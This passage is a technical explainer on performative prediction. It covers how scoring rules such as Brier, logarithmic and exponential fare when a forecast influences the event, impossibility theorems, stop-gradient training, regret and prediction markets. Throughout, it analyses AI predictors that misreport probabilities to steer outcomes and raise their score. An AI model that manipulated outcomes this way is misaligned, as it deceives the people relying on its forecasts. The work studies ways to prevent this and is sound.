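| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.093 | 0.179 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.213 |

The error shrinks at strong influence because the report cannot go beyond 0 or 1 and because the outcome follows the report so closely that even an extreme forecast is nearly accurate. The logarithmic rule then loses most of its advantage over the Brier rule. With p* = 0.6 and α = 0.8, the predictor reports about 0.973 under the logarithmic rule when the true probability is about 0.899, an error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with eight under the Brier rule.

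Distances from the fixed point do not fall in the same way. Under the Brier rule, the largest distance rises to 0.5 at α = 0.5 and stays there. Under the logarithmic rule, it is about 0.22 at α = 0.5 and about 0.46 at α = 0.8.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* gives a threshold for the strength of influence below which the expected loss is convex in the model's parameters, so it has no separate local minima. This threshold is half the influence up to which repeated retraining provably converges. For the Brier rule with linear influence, the two values are 0.5 and 1, which explains why α = 0.5 is the turning point. Below 0.5, the expected score has a single peak, which lies within the range of possible reports for suitable fixed points. Above 0.5, the expected score is U-shaped, and the predictor reports one end of the range. The change is less abrupt for the logarithmic rule, where some fixed points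 still reach the limit until α is about 0.59.

The simulations also show large errors in different parts of the range, some at weak influence. For instance, with α = 0.1 and a fixed point of about 0.944, a predictor scored by the Brier rule reports 1 when the true probability is 0.95. Under the logarithmic rule, the largest error at the same α is about 2.2 percentage points.

### Simulations with five outcomes

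With five outcomes, the influence can differ from one outcome to another, so a single number α no longer describes it. Oesterheld and colleagues used linear functions f(p) = Ap, where A is a five-by-five table of numbers. Each column of A is the distribution that results if the predictor declares one outcome certain, and any other report produces the corresponding weighted average of the columns. They drew each column at random, with all distributions equally likely, and computed the best report under the Brier rule. They abandoned 52 of the 1,000 functions because the computation took longer than 120 seconds, which left 948. If the abandoned cases were unusual, leaving them out could affect the averages slightly.

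The mean inaccuracy was 0.100 in Euclidean distance, with quartiles of 0.042, 0.076 and 0.138. An inaccuracy of 0.1 could mean that the predictor overstates the probability of one outcome by about nine percentage points and understates each of the other four by a little over two. The mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152, with quartiles of 0.044, 0.092 and 0.210. Inaccuracy and distance from the fixed point had a correlation of 0.958, so the extreme separation in Proposition 3 was not typical of these functions.

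The limit that uses only the influence was very loose. With five outcomes it is about 0.894L, and it exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average, about four times the inaccuracy. It assumes that the predictor is certain of one outcome, where g is largest, and that the predictor's influence acts in the worst direction. The first assumption is unnecessary once the report is known. Under the Brier rule, the ratio of g to the curvature is the distance between the report and the uniform distribution, which gives each outcome 20%. Using this distance for the actual report reduced the average excess to 0.064. A user can apply this tighter limit only after seeing the report, and still needs to know how strong the influence is.

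The position of the fixed point mattered at least as much as the strength of the influence. Inaccuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with the fixed point's distance from the uniform distribution and about 0.31 with the largest stretching factor of A. Near the uniform distribution, a predictor's Brier score is almost the same whichever outcome occurs, so the predictor gains little by shifting probability between outcomes.

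### From linear models to real forecasts

The simulations show that the limits are not just the result of a cautious proof, and that errors of five or ten percentage points can occur without an unusual influence function. They do not show how wrong real forecasts are likely to be, because that depends on how strongly people react. The five-outcome results imply an average stretching factor of about 0.56, which is a lot of influence for a forecast to have. If a forecast can shift an event's probability by at most one point for every hundred points of change in the report, the Brier error is at most half a percentage point. L is also hard to measure for real forecasts, because people react only to the published forecast and nobody sees how they would have reacted to the others.

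Linear functions also cannot represent sudden reactions to thresholds, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as common in practice. A function with a jump may have no fixed point from which to measure distance. It also has no finite Lipschitz constant L, so a user who knows only that people react to thresholds cannot use L to limit the error.

Theorem 3 requires f to be differentiable only at the optimal report, so it can still apply when f jumps elsewhere. But the optimal report is often exactly at a threshold. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6 if the forecast is below 0.8, and 0.7 if the forecast is 0.8 or higher. The only fixed point is 0.6, which has an expected Brier score of −0.24. Reporting 0.8 has an expected score of −0.22, the highest of any report, so the predictor exaggerates just enough to raise the probability to 0.7.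 The forecast is wrong by ten percentage points, although f is flat on both sides of the threshold.

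## Whether a better scoring rule can remove the error

With two outcomes, the error of the best report is at most L|g|/g′, where L is the strength of the predictor's influence, |g| is the rule's stake, and g′ is its curvature. A principal usually cannot change L but can choose a rule whose stake is small compared with its curvature. This requires changing the shape of the honest-score function G. Larger payments do not help, because paying the predictor ten times as much multiplies both the stake and the curvature by ten.

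### The exponential rule

Suppose the principal wants |g|/g′ to be at most 1/K at every report, for some large number K. Where g is positive, g′ must then be at least K times g, so the stake has to grow at a proportional rate of K or more, like a debt at compound interest. The function g(p) = e^(Kp) grows at exactly this rate, and it is the slope of

G(p) = e^(Kp)/K.

The tangent formula turns this curve into a scoring rule that gives the predictor e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not. Since G is strictly convex, the rule is strictly proper. Its ratio of stake to curvature is 1/K at every report, so the error is at most L/K.

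Oesterheld and colleagues use this rule to prove their Theorem 5. For any L and any positive error limit, some strictly proper rule for two outcomes keeps the best report's error within that limit. If L is below 1, a large enough K also keeps the report as close as desired to the fixed point, since the distance is at most L/((1 − L)K). In the Euclidean units of their proof, the error is at most √2·L/K, so guaranteeing an error of at most ε requires a K of at least √2·L/ε. The K printed in the paper guarantees only 2ε. The K printed for the distance from the fixed point should be √2·L/((1 − L)ε).

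In the linear influence model, the best report under the exponential rule is

p = p* + α/(K(1 − α)),

unless this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The error is then α/K wherever the fixed point lies. With p* = 0.6 and α = 0.25, a K of 25 leads the predictor to report about 0.613 when the true probability is about 0.603. Under the Brier rule it reports 0.65 when the true probability is 0.6125. Doubling K halves the error, but no finite K makes it zero.

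Under the Brier rule, the predictor makes the more likely outcome even more likely. The exponential rule always gives it a positive stake in the event happening, so it always shifts its report to make the event more likely. In the traffic example with p* = 0.6 and α = −0.5, a predictor scored with K = 50 reports about 0.593, and the probability of a jam rises to about 0.603. If p* were 0.4, the exponential rule would still lead the predictor to understate the risk, whereas the Brier rule would lead it to overstate the risk.

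This one-sided stake matters most when there are several fixed points. In the bank-run example, an expert paid by the exponential rule with K = 50 publishes a forecast of about 92.7%, and the true probability of a run is then about 91.6%. The forecast is accurate to about one percentage point, but the bank very probably fails. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that any strictly proper rule for two outcomes gives the predictor a reason to prefer some fixed points over others. Because G is convex, the fixed point with the highest value of G is always either the lowest or the highest one.

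The principal can at least choose the direction of the error. The mirror-image rule, G(p) = e^(K(1 − p))/K, gives the expert a stake in the bank's survival. With K = 50, the expert reports about 8.9% and the true probability is about 9.6%. To choose between the two rules, the principal has to know in advance which outcome is better, but not how depositors react. The chosen rule then makes the expert actively favour that outcome.

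### What the exponential rule costs

If the influence L is 0.5 and the principal wants an error of at most one percentage point, K must be 50. Under the exponential rule, the expected loss from overstating a true probability of p by a fixed amount is proportional to e^(Kp). That loss is therefore e^(50/6), or about 4,200, times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2.

The next table gives this disparity for several strengths of influence, always with an error of at most 0.01.

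| Influence L | Required K | Cost of a misreport at 2/3 relative to 1/2 | Cost at 3/4 relative to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 64 | 270,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4,200 | 72 billion |

When influence is weak, at L = 0.05, the largest possible error under the Brier rule is 2.5 percentage points. The exponential rule cuts this to one point, with a disparity in penalties that a principal might accept. The logarithmic rule does nearly as well, with a largest error of about 1.1 points. When influence is stronger, at L = 0.5, keeping the report within 0.01 of the fixed point requires K = 100, and a misreport at 2/3 is then penalized about 17 million times as heavily as one at 1/2.

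To put these ratios in money, suppose a human forecaster is paid by the score, K is 50, and the principal sets the scale so that overstating a 50% chance by one point costs one cent in expected pay. The same one-point overstatement costs about $42 when the chance is 2/3, about $4.9 million when it is 90%, and about two billionths of a cent when it is 10%. The forecaster's stake in the event, meaning how much more they are paid if it happens than if it doesn't, is $2.85 for a report of 50% and about $1.4 billion for a report of 90%.

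The principal could scale down all the payments until the largest stake is $1,000. But overstating a 50% chance by one percentage point would then cost the forecaster about five billionths of a cent, and no forecaster would work carefully to avoid that loss. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise consider it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2.

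Training an AI model with this rule creates a similar problem. A perfect optimiser would still give its best report on every question, since multiplying a question's score by a positive constant does not change which report is best. Real training only approximates the optimum, and it reduces errors mainly where they lower the score most. With K = 50, a model that reports 0 when the true probability is 1/2 loses less than a fifth as much score as one that overstates a probability of 2/3 by 0.1 percentage points. Training would therefore mainly improve the model's answers to questions with high probabilities, and the model could be far less accurate near 1/2 than near 2/3.

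Rounding adds to the difficulty. With K = 50, the same error matters about 500 million times as much at 90% as at 50%, but computers often store numbers to only about seven significant digits. When the training program adds up the corrections from many questions, rounding can therefore erase those from questions near 50%.

### Why every accurate rule has this disparity

A different curve might achieve the same accuracy at a lower cost. One improvement is to let the stake change sign in the middle, as in the symmetric rule

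G(p) = cosh(K(p − 1/2))/K,

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). The ratio of stake to curvature is again at most 1/K. With K = 50, the curvature at 1/4 and 3/4 is now the same, and about 134,000 times as large as at 1/2. The exponential rule has a disparity of 72 billion over the same range. The symmetric rule roughly halves the exponent, because the stake has to grow only from the middle to each end.

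Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that no rule avoids exponential disparity. Suppose a proper rule keeps the error of the best report below ε under every f with Lipschitz constant L, and let δ = ε/(L + 1). Take any range of true probabilities from a to b, where a is at least 3ε and b at most 1 − 4ε. Somewhere in this range, overstating the probability by 4δ costs at least

(L/(2L + 6)) · (3(L + 1)/(L + 3))^((L + 1)(b − a)/(8ε) − 5/2)

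times as much as it does somewhere else in the range. For a fixed L, the expression grows exponentially in 1/ε. The range could be from 1/4 to 3/4, so the disparity does not come from extreme forecasts. In this respect it is unlike the infinite penalty of the logarithmic rule, which applies only to claims of certainty.

The proof uses a case in which a higher report makes the event less likely. For any probability p₀, let f fall at the greatest permitted rate, L, as the report rises, so that f(p) = p₀ − L(p − p₀). Where this line would leave the range from 0 to 1, f stays at 1 or 0. The only fixed point is p₀, and a report at distance d from it has an error of (L + 1)d. If the best report has an error of at most ε, it must therefore lie within δ of p₀. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.0067.

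Now compare the best report p with a report that is lower by 2δ. The lower report makes the event more likely by 2Lδ. If the predictor has a positive stake there, this is worth 2Lδ · g(p − 2δ). The predictor prefers p only if the rule makes the lower report costly enough to outweigh this gain. At a given probability of the event, the advantage of p over the lower report is at most (ε + 2δ) times the difference between their stakes. The stake must therefore rise enough between the two reports, and substituting ε = (L + 1)δ gives

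g(p) ≥ (3(L + 1)/(L + 3)) · g(p − 2δ).

For L = 0.5, the factor is 9/7, so the stake must grow by at least 29% between two reports that are about 1.3 percentage points apart.

Since p₀ could be almost anywhere, such a jump must occur in every short stretch of the range where the stake is positive. The stake never falls as the report rises, so it grows by at least the same factor over every interval of length 4δ there, which makes its growth exponential. A mirror-image argument applies where the stake is negative. A principal can choose where the stake changes sign, but one side of that point always covers at least half of the range. The penalty for a misreport depends on how fast the stake changes, so it must vary exponentially too. None of these steps uses a derivative of g, so a rule whose curve G has kinks does no better.

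The explicit formula greatly understates the disparity at moderate accuracy. For L = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees a factor of only about 3, even over the widest permitted range. For ε = 0.001, it guarantees about 8 × 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore shows that extreme accuracy requires a very large disparity, but it does not by itself show that keeping the error to one percentage point does.

For smooth rules, the condition for an optimal report suggests that the stakes needed to keep the error small are much closer to those of the exponential and symmetric rules. When f has slope L or −L at the best report, the error is exactly L|g|/g′. To keep it below ε wherever the best report might lie, |g| must change at a proportional rate of at least L/ε, which is the rate at which the exponential rule's stake grows.

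### What a third outcome changes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Theorem 7 that with three outcomes and any positive L, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When the influence is weak, this error is at least proportional to L.

In the earlier election example, the predictor puts A ahead of B, although their chances are equal, because this helps C, the favourite.

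A principal might respond by penalising errors about A and B more heavily. Adding 1.5(p_A − p_B)² to the Brier rule's G quadruples the curvature in the direction that shifts probability between A and B, and keeps the rule strictly proper. In this election, the best forecast then gives A a lead of 2.3 points, so it is wrong about each candidate by about 1.1 points, compared with five under the Brier rule.

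But the same change makes the predictor's score depend more on whether A or B wins. Suppose that in another election the self-consistent forecast gives A 36.7%, B 30% and C 33.3%. Each point added to the forecast for C above 33.3% shifts 0.3 points of actual probability from B to A and leaves C's actual chance unchanged. The predictor overstates C's chance by about 1.5 points under the Brier rule, but by more than ten points under the modified rule, where it puts C at 43.6%. The error is larger because the predictor now gains four times as much from a given increase in A's lead over B, which it can produce by overstating C's chance.

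No choice of G avoids this trade-off entirely. With three outcomes, G is a bowl-shaped surface over the triangle of possible forecasts. Its contours connect honest forecasts with the same expected score, and its gradient g points uphill, at right angles to the contour. If f moves the outcome distribution uphill whenever the predictor shifts its report along a contour, a small shift s raises the expected score by about ‖g‖ · L · s.

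The penalty for such a misreport is ‖g‖ times the amount by which the contour bends away from a straight line over the distance s. If the contour there is an arc of a circle with radius R, this amount is about s²/(2R). The gain and the penalty are both proportional to ‖g‖, so the predictor's best shift, about LR, depends on the bend of the contour but not on the size of the gradient.

To shrink the error, the principal would need contours that bend sharply everywhere, but a curve that encloses a sizeable region has to be fairly straight somewhere. The modified rule above turns the Brier rule's circular contours into ellipses, which bend sharply at their tips, where the first election lies, but are flatter along their sides, where the second one lies. Making the bowl exponentially steep does not help if it leaves the contours unchanged. The exponential rule can succeed with two outcomes because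 honest reports with the same expected score are then at most two separate points, so the predictor cannot move along a contour.

The full proof starts with a circle of radius √6/12, or about 0.204, around the centre of the triangle. It takes the contour of G through the point on this circle where G is highest. The contour encloses the circle and touches it at that point, so it bends no more sharply there than the circle does. The direction of g changes little along a short section of this contour, and the proof builds the influence function around that section. Under this function, a sideways misreport of a certain size scores better than every report whose error is below half that size.

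For small L, the proof gives an unavoidable error of about (√6/192)L, or 0.013L, in Euclidean distance. With L = 0.1, this is equivalent to overstating one candidate's chance by only about 0.09 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. The rough calculation with the shift of LR gives a larger figure for smooth rules, about 0.2L, because the contour's radius is at least 0.204 where it touches the circle. The Brier rule's limit for three outcomes is about 0.82L. A better rule may therefore reduce the largest error considerably, but it cannot remove it.

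The theorem still applies when the question is split into parts, if one predictor receives the total score. Suppose the principal asks separately for the chance that each of three candidates wins, requires the answers to add up to 1, and scores each by the exponential rule. The total is itself a proper scoring rule for three outcomes, so the predictor may still misstate one candidate's chance to improve its score on another.

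### Why regularising the loss does not help

In machine learning, Perdomo and colleagues shrink the corresponding gap, between the stable and optimal models, by adding a regularisation term that penalises the squared distance between the model's parameters and a reference point. The term increases the curvature of the loss without changing how the data affect the loss, because the term does not depend on the data. A strong enough penalty therefore brings the two models as close together as desired.

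Perdomo and colleagues add the penalty term to losses with too little curvature so that repeated retraining converges. Without it, retraining can jump back and forth between two extreme models forever. If the influence L is below 1, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge to a model whose loss is within order √L/(1 − L) of the lowest possible loss. This guarantee is useful to someone who only wants a low loss.

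A forecast also has to be accurate, and regularisation can pull it away from the true probability. Suppose the principal subtracts r(p − 1/2)² from the Brier score, a penalty that favours reports near one half. With r = 1, a predictor that has no influence on the outcome reports 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9, so the rule is no longer proper.

When the prediction influences the outcome, the regularised rule brings the stable and optimal reports closer together, but neither is a fixed point. With p* = 0.6, α = 0.25 and r = 1, the stable report is about 0.543 and the optimal report is about 0.55, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points under the plain Brier rule to about 0.7. The optimal report produces a probability of 0.5875, so it is 3.75 points too low. Under the plain Brier rule, it was too high by the same amount. A stronger penalty would move both reports closer to one half,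 whatever the true probability.

The exponential rule avoids this. It also raises the curvature, but its rewards still come from the tangents of a convex curve, so the honest report is best whenever the predictor has no influence on the outcome. The regularisation term adds curvature without changing how much the predictor's reward depends on the outcome, which breaks the link between slope and curvature that makes a rule proper.

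A penalty of exactly the right strength can still cancel the effect of influence. The bonus of αp(1 − p) discussed earlier is such a penalty, with r = α, plus a constant.

Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, found a similar relationship for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. In their model, developers repeatedly retrain a prediction rule on data that its earlier use has changed. When there are enough data to estimate the coefficients exactly, the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the rule's influence on the data.

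For example, suppose a feature has variance 1 and a correct coefficient of 1, and using the model adds 0.2 times the model's coefficient to the feature's effect. Retraining without a penalty ends at a coefficient of 1.25, while a penalty of 0.2 brings it back to 1. If the multiplier is instead 0.1 for one feature and 0.3 for another, uncorrelated feature, the same penalty gives coefficients of about 0.91 and 1.11, so a single penalty cannot correct both.

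The best penalty can be negative if the model's influence weakens the features' effects. Cyffers and colleagues find that when there are more features than data points, influence that reinforces existing trends can reduce the error of an optimally regularised model, because the stronger penalty it requires also makes the estimates less noisy.

They measure success on data the model has not influenced. By that standard, the right forecast of a bank run is the probability that would hold if the newspaper had printed nothing, and this figure can become wrong once depositors read it.

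## Predictors that treat their influence as fixed

The impossibility results concern a predictor that maximises S(p, f(p)), and so takes into account how each report changes the outcome. In the running example, with p* = 0.6 and an influence of 0.25, this predictor reports 0.65 under the Brier rule. A predictor could instead treat its current belief about the outcome, q, as fixed and look for the report p that maximises S(p, q), ignoring that q changes with p.

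Under a strictly proper rule, this second predictor can settle only on a fixed point of f. For any constant q, S(p, q) is highest only at p = q, so a report p* is performatively stable exactly when p* = f(p*).

The report of 0.65 is therefore unstable. It produces a probability of 0.6125, and if that probability stayed the same, changing the report to 0.6125 would raise the expected score from −0.23875 to about −0.2373. But the change would lower the probability to about 0.6031, and the expected score would fall to about −0.2395. Because the predictor ignores its influence, it moves to a report that scores slightly worse but is closer to the probability it produces.

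Oesterheld and colleagues also describe stability as an equilibrium between two players. The first player chooses a report p and receives S(p, q), so it does best by setting p = q. The second chooses a belief q and receives S(q, f(p)), so it does best by setting q = f(p). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, so both equalities hold and p is a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson suggest in an earlier online post that the players could be two parts of one AI system, one that makes predictions and one that updates beliefs.

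The result depends on both players choosing at the same time. If the first player moves first and knows the second will respond with f(p), it maximises S(p, f(p)) and reports 0.65 again. Perdomo and colleagues described this sequential version in 2020.

### Repeated maximisation

To find a stable report, a predictor can repeatedly choose the best report for the distribution that its last report would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for the distribution f(p) is f(p) itself, so the method is the same repeated application of f that finds the fixed point in Banach's theorem:

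p(t+1) = f(p(t)).

A predictor that starts at the optimal report of 0.65 moves to 0.6125, then 0.6031, then 0.6008. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 0.6. Any strictly proper scoring rule gives the same numbers.

The method converges from every starting point if L is below 1. It converges from starting points near p* if f is continuously differentiable at p* and |f′(p*)| is below 1. With more than two outcomes, the condition on f′(p*) becomes that every eigenvalue of the matrix J_f at p* has an absolute value below 1.

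If people react more strongly, the method can cycle. Suppose each extra point in the forecast of a traffic jam lowers the probability of a jam by 1.25 points, so that f(p) = 1.125 − 1.25p, cut off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 0.5, and the predictor stays there only if it starts there. If it starts at 0.6, it moves to 0.375, then 0.656, 0.305, 0.744, 0.195, 0.881, 0.023 and 1. After that it alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and the outcome is always the opposite of what it forecast.

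In the Covid-19 example, where the government imposes distancing if the forecast is above 1/2, repeated maximisation alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the first forecast, because no stable report exists. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by estimating a separate forecast for each government response. If the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision, then the chance of an outbreak given that decision doesn't depend on the forecast, so retraining has a fixed target. They prove that in such cases, estimates based on suitable scoring rules are correct and do not change with further retraining.

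### Stopping the gradient

A predictor can also approach a fixed point in smaller steps. For two outcomes, the gradient of S(p, f(p)) is the sum of an accuracy term, g′(p)(f(p) − p), and an influence term, g(p)f′(p). Repeated gradient steps keep the accuracy term and delete the influence term:

p(t+1) = p(t) + η · g′(p(t)) · (f(p(t)) − p(t)).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If a step would take the prediction below 0 or above 1, the predictor stops at that limit.

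Programmers call this a stop-gradient. The machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch include functions that leave a number unchanged but make the program treat it as a constant when calculating derivatives. Applying one of them to f(p) removes the influence term.

The table gives both terms for the running example under the Brier rule.

| Report | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full gradient |
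|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.65 | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −0.150 | 0.100 | −0.050 |

The full gradient is zero at the optimal report of 0.65, while the accuracy term is zero at the fixed point of 0.60. If the curvature g′ is positive, the accuracy term is zero only at fixed points. With a learning rate of 0.1, a predictor that starts at 0.65 and follows only the accuracy term moves to 0.6425, then 0.6361, then 0.6307, covering 15% of the remaining distance to 0.60 at each step.

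Under the Brier rule, a learning rate of 1/2 moves the prediction from p to f(p) in one step, which is the same update as repeated maximisation. Smaller steps can converge where repeated maximisation cycles. In the steep traffic example, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction from 0.6 to 0.555, then 0.530, then 0.517.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that with two outcomes, small enough steps converge to the fixed point p* from nearby starting points if f and g have continuous derivatives at p*, f′(p*) is below 1, and the curvature at p* is positive. A steep negative slope therefore doesn't prevent convergence, although it requires smaller steps. A slope above 1 does prevent it, because f(p) is then on the same side of p* as p but further away, so every step moves the prediction away from p*.

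With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove local convergence if f stretches every small change at p* by a factor below γ/β, where γ and β are the smallest and largest curvatures of G there. Under the Brier rule, the two curvatures are equal, so the threshold is 1. Under the logarithmic rule with a fixed point of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), they are about 7.4 and 20, so the threshold is about 0.37. The thresholds differ because the proof uses a step size of 1/β. With sufficiently small steps, a factor below 1 is enough for either rule.

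### Learning from single outcomes

So far the predictor has known f(p), but a developer who trains a predictor on real events sees only whether each event happened. In the simplest version of this training, the predictor reports p, the event happens or doesn't, and the program moves p along the gradient of the score for that outcome.

By then the outcome is a recorded 1 or 0, so the program cannot calculate how the report affected it. If the predictor reports 0.65 under the Brier rule, the gradient is 0.7 if the event happens and −1.3 if it does not. The event has a probability of 0.6125, so the average gradient is 0.6125 × 0.7 − 0.3875 × 1.3 = −0.075, which equals the accuracy term. Ordinary supervised training thus stops the gradient even if the developer has never thought about influence. Oesterheld and colleagues do not prove that this noisy version converges, but they cite a 2020 result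 by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues that proves convergence for performative prediction under suitable conditions.

Averaging the gradient over a batch of outcomes has the same effect. A developer can also train on the average of all past scores, as in the "backwards-facing oracle" that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2018. Under the Brier rule, the report with the best average past score is the event's past frequency, so training pulls the oracle's report towards that frequency. After 100 days, one more day changes the frequency of traffic jams by at most about one percentage point. Treutlein and Hudson show that if this oracle's reports settle on a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value is a fixed point, provided that f is continuous and the rule is smooth with positive curvature. They do not show that the reports always settle.

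Other training methods include the influence term. In reinforcement learning, a program can try random reports and make the ones that score well more likely. Or it can estimate the average score of every possible report and pick the best, which in the running example would be 0.65. Two developers can therefore get different predictors from the same scoring rule and the same events if one differentiates the score of the recorded outcome and the other searches for the report with the best average score. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm, which is designed to estimate the influence term, also leads to the optimal report.

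Some scores have no derivative with respect to the report, so a developer may need reinforcement learning anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest borrowing from "decoupled approval", a 2020 method by Uesato and colleagues. In that method, the program independently draws an action to take and an action to submit for rating, so that the action taken cannot affect its own rating.

### Regret with and without influence

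Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the amount by which a better strategy would have outscored it. When reports affect outcomes, the definition has to specify which outcomes the better strategy is scored on.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare the predictor with a rival that faces the same outcomes. In round t, the rival knows the predictor's report P(t) and the distribution f(P(t)) that it produces, but not the outcome Y(t). Its best choice is to report f(P(t)), so the regret over T rounds is the sum of

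S(f(P(t)), Y(t)) − S(P(t), Y(t)).

On average, each round adds the divergence between the report and the distribution it produces. Under the Brier rule, this is the squared difference between the two. In the running example, always reporting 0.65 adds about 0.0014 per round, or 1.4 over 1,000 rounds, while always reporting 0.60 adds nothing.

Their Theorem 10 generalises this example. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per round falls to zero, or below it, as the number of rounds grows. Under a strictly proper rule, with probability 1, a predictor has sublinear regret if and only if its average error, |P(t) − f(P(t))|, falls to zero. The theorem assumes that the scores have bounded variance, and that f and the expected scores are continuous on a closed set containing all the reports. A predictor scored by the logarithmic rule can meet these conditions by keeping its reports away from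 0 and 1.

The reports do not have to converge. In the bank example, an expert who alternated daily between printing 10% and 90% would have no regret on average, since both are fixed points. If the reports converge, their limit is a fixed point exactly when regret is sublinear.

In 2022, Jagadeesan and colleagues defined regret differently, with the rival facing the outcomes that its own choices would have produced. In the running example, the two definitions rank the reports in opposite orders.

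| Report in every round | Average regret if the rival faces the same outcomes | Average regret if the rival faces its own outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.00125 |
| 0.65 | 0.00141 | 0 |

"No regret" can therefore describe either an honest forecaster or one that steers the outcome as profitably as possible.

Regret also depends on what information the rival has. A rival given each outcome in advance would always report 1 or 0 correctly and get the best possible Brier score, 0. The predictor's regret would then be its own score with the sign reversed, so minimising regret would again mean maximising S(p, f(p)).

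A principal who does not know f cannot calculate the regret of a single round. But if the same situation recurs many times and the predictor always reports 65%, the principal can see that the event happens only about 61% of the time.

### Markets with many small traders

A predictor that takes full account of its influence may still report almost honestly if that influence is small enough. Oesterheld and colleagues show this for a simplified prediction market. Each trader i submits a report pᵢ and has a weight wᵢ equal to its share of the market's capital. The market price p̂ is the weighted average of the reports. The event then happens with probability f(p̂), and each trader receives a strictly proper score for its own report.

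In a Nash equilibrium with two outcomes, the error of a trader whose report lies strictly between 0 and 1 is

|pᵢ − f(p̂)| = wᵢ · |f′(p̂)| · |g(pᵢ)|/g′(pᵢ).

This is the error of a lone predictor multiplied by the trader's weight. A trader receives the whole penalty for its own misreport but moves the price by only a fraction wᵢ of the change in its report. Suppose f has a finite Lipschitz constant and the ratio of slope to curvature is bounded above. Then making all the weights small enough brings every report and the market price as close as desired to the probability of the event.

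For equal traders under the Brier rule, with p* = 0.6 and α = 0.25, solving this condition gives the following equilibria.

| Number of traders | Each trader's report | Resulting probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6500 | 0.6125 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.6200 | 0.6050 | 0.0150 |
| 10 | 0.6034 | 0.6009 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.6003 | 0.6001 | 0.0003 |

One large trader can make the market price less accurate. Suppose one trader has half of the weight and 50 others share the rest equally. In equilibrium, the large trader reports about 0.617, the small ones report about 0.603 and the price is about 0.610, while the event has a probability of about 0.602. The small traders' reports are off by less than 0.03 percentage points and the price by about 0.75. Treutlein and Hudson point out that an observer would get a better forecast from the small traders' reports than from the market price. But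 if everyone used those reports, they would start to influence the event, and the model would no longer describe the market.

Each trader in this model knows f and submits one report, at the same time as the others. The theorem applies to equilibria in which no trader randomises, but it does not show that such an equilibrium always exists. It also does not address private information or repeated trading. Traders who could bind themselves to act together would have the influence of a single trader with their combined weight. A hundred equal traders would each score slightly better if they all reported 0.65 than if they all reported 0.60.

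### Beliefs that change the facts

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which a person's beliefs, even unspoken ones, affect the facts. Epistemic decision theories evaluate a person's credences, or degrees of belief, by their expected accuracy, as if the credences were choices. In 2013, Hilary Greaves compared several of these theories on cases where accuracy depends on which credences the person adopts.

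In one case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If c is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten comes out to play with probability 1 − c/2.

Suppose Emily's accuracy is the sum of her Brier scores for all eleven children. If she believes what she sees and is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the other ten comes out with probability 0.5. Her best credence for each of them is then 0.5, so her expected total is 0 − 10 × 0.25 = −2.5. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, she loses 1 point, but the other ten are now certain to come out and she can predict this perfectly, for a total of −1. She therefore maximises expected accuracy by denying what she plainly sees. *Counterfactualism Handout*, an undated philosophy handout, calls such an offer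 an "epistemic bribe", in which someone believes an obvious falsehood because doing so would cause enough true beliefs.

If Emily treats the facts as fixed while she chooses her credences, she rejects the bribe. The child in front of her is there whatever she believes, so her best credence in that is 1. Each of the other children then comes out with probability 0.5, so her best credence for each is 0.5, and no other set of credences is stable.

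Emily can gain from a false belief only if she has beliefs about several children. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that in their setting, a misreport can raise the predictor's score even when it answers a single yes-or-no question.

They also connect the two kinds of predictor with two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what the agent should expect on learning that it has chosen that option. Causal decision theory counts only what the option would bring about. A predictor that maximises S(p, f(p)) follows the evidential version. A predictor that follows the causal version would treat the outcome's probability as beyond its control if it believed that its report was correlated with the outcome but did not cause it. This could happen if someone had simulated the predictor and acted on the result before it made its report.

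Such a predictor still has to decide which probability to assume, since its choice of report is evidence about the outcome. It can do this using Richard Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability. A decision is ratifiable if an agent that assumes it has made that decision still considers it best. In the running example, a predictor that has decided to report 0.65 expects a probability of 0.6125 and would rather report that. Only 0.60 is ratifiable, because it is the only report that matches the probability the predictor expects after deciding on it. In general, the ratifiable reports are the equilibria of the game between report and belief. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the same equilibria would result from a "deliberational" causal theory discussed by Greaves, in which an agent adjusts its beliefs about its own choice as it deliberates.

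This connection does not extend to most public forecasts, because their influence is causal. Depositors withdraw their money because of what the newspaper prints, and a causal decision theorist who knew this would count the effect. The children in the summerhouse also react to Emily's belief, so causal reasoning alone doesn't protect her from the bribe. Greaves found that one variant of the causal theory handles most of the cases she considers well, but none of the theories gives the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's. To forecast honestly about the bank, the predictor has to leave out an effect it knows is real.

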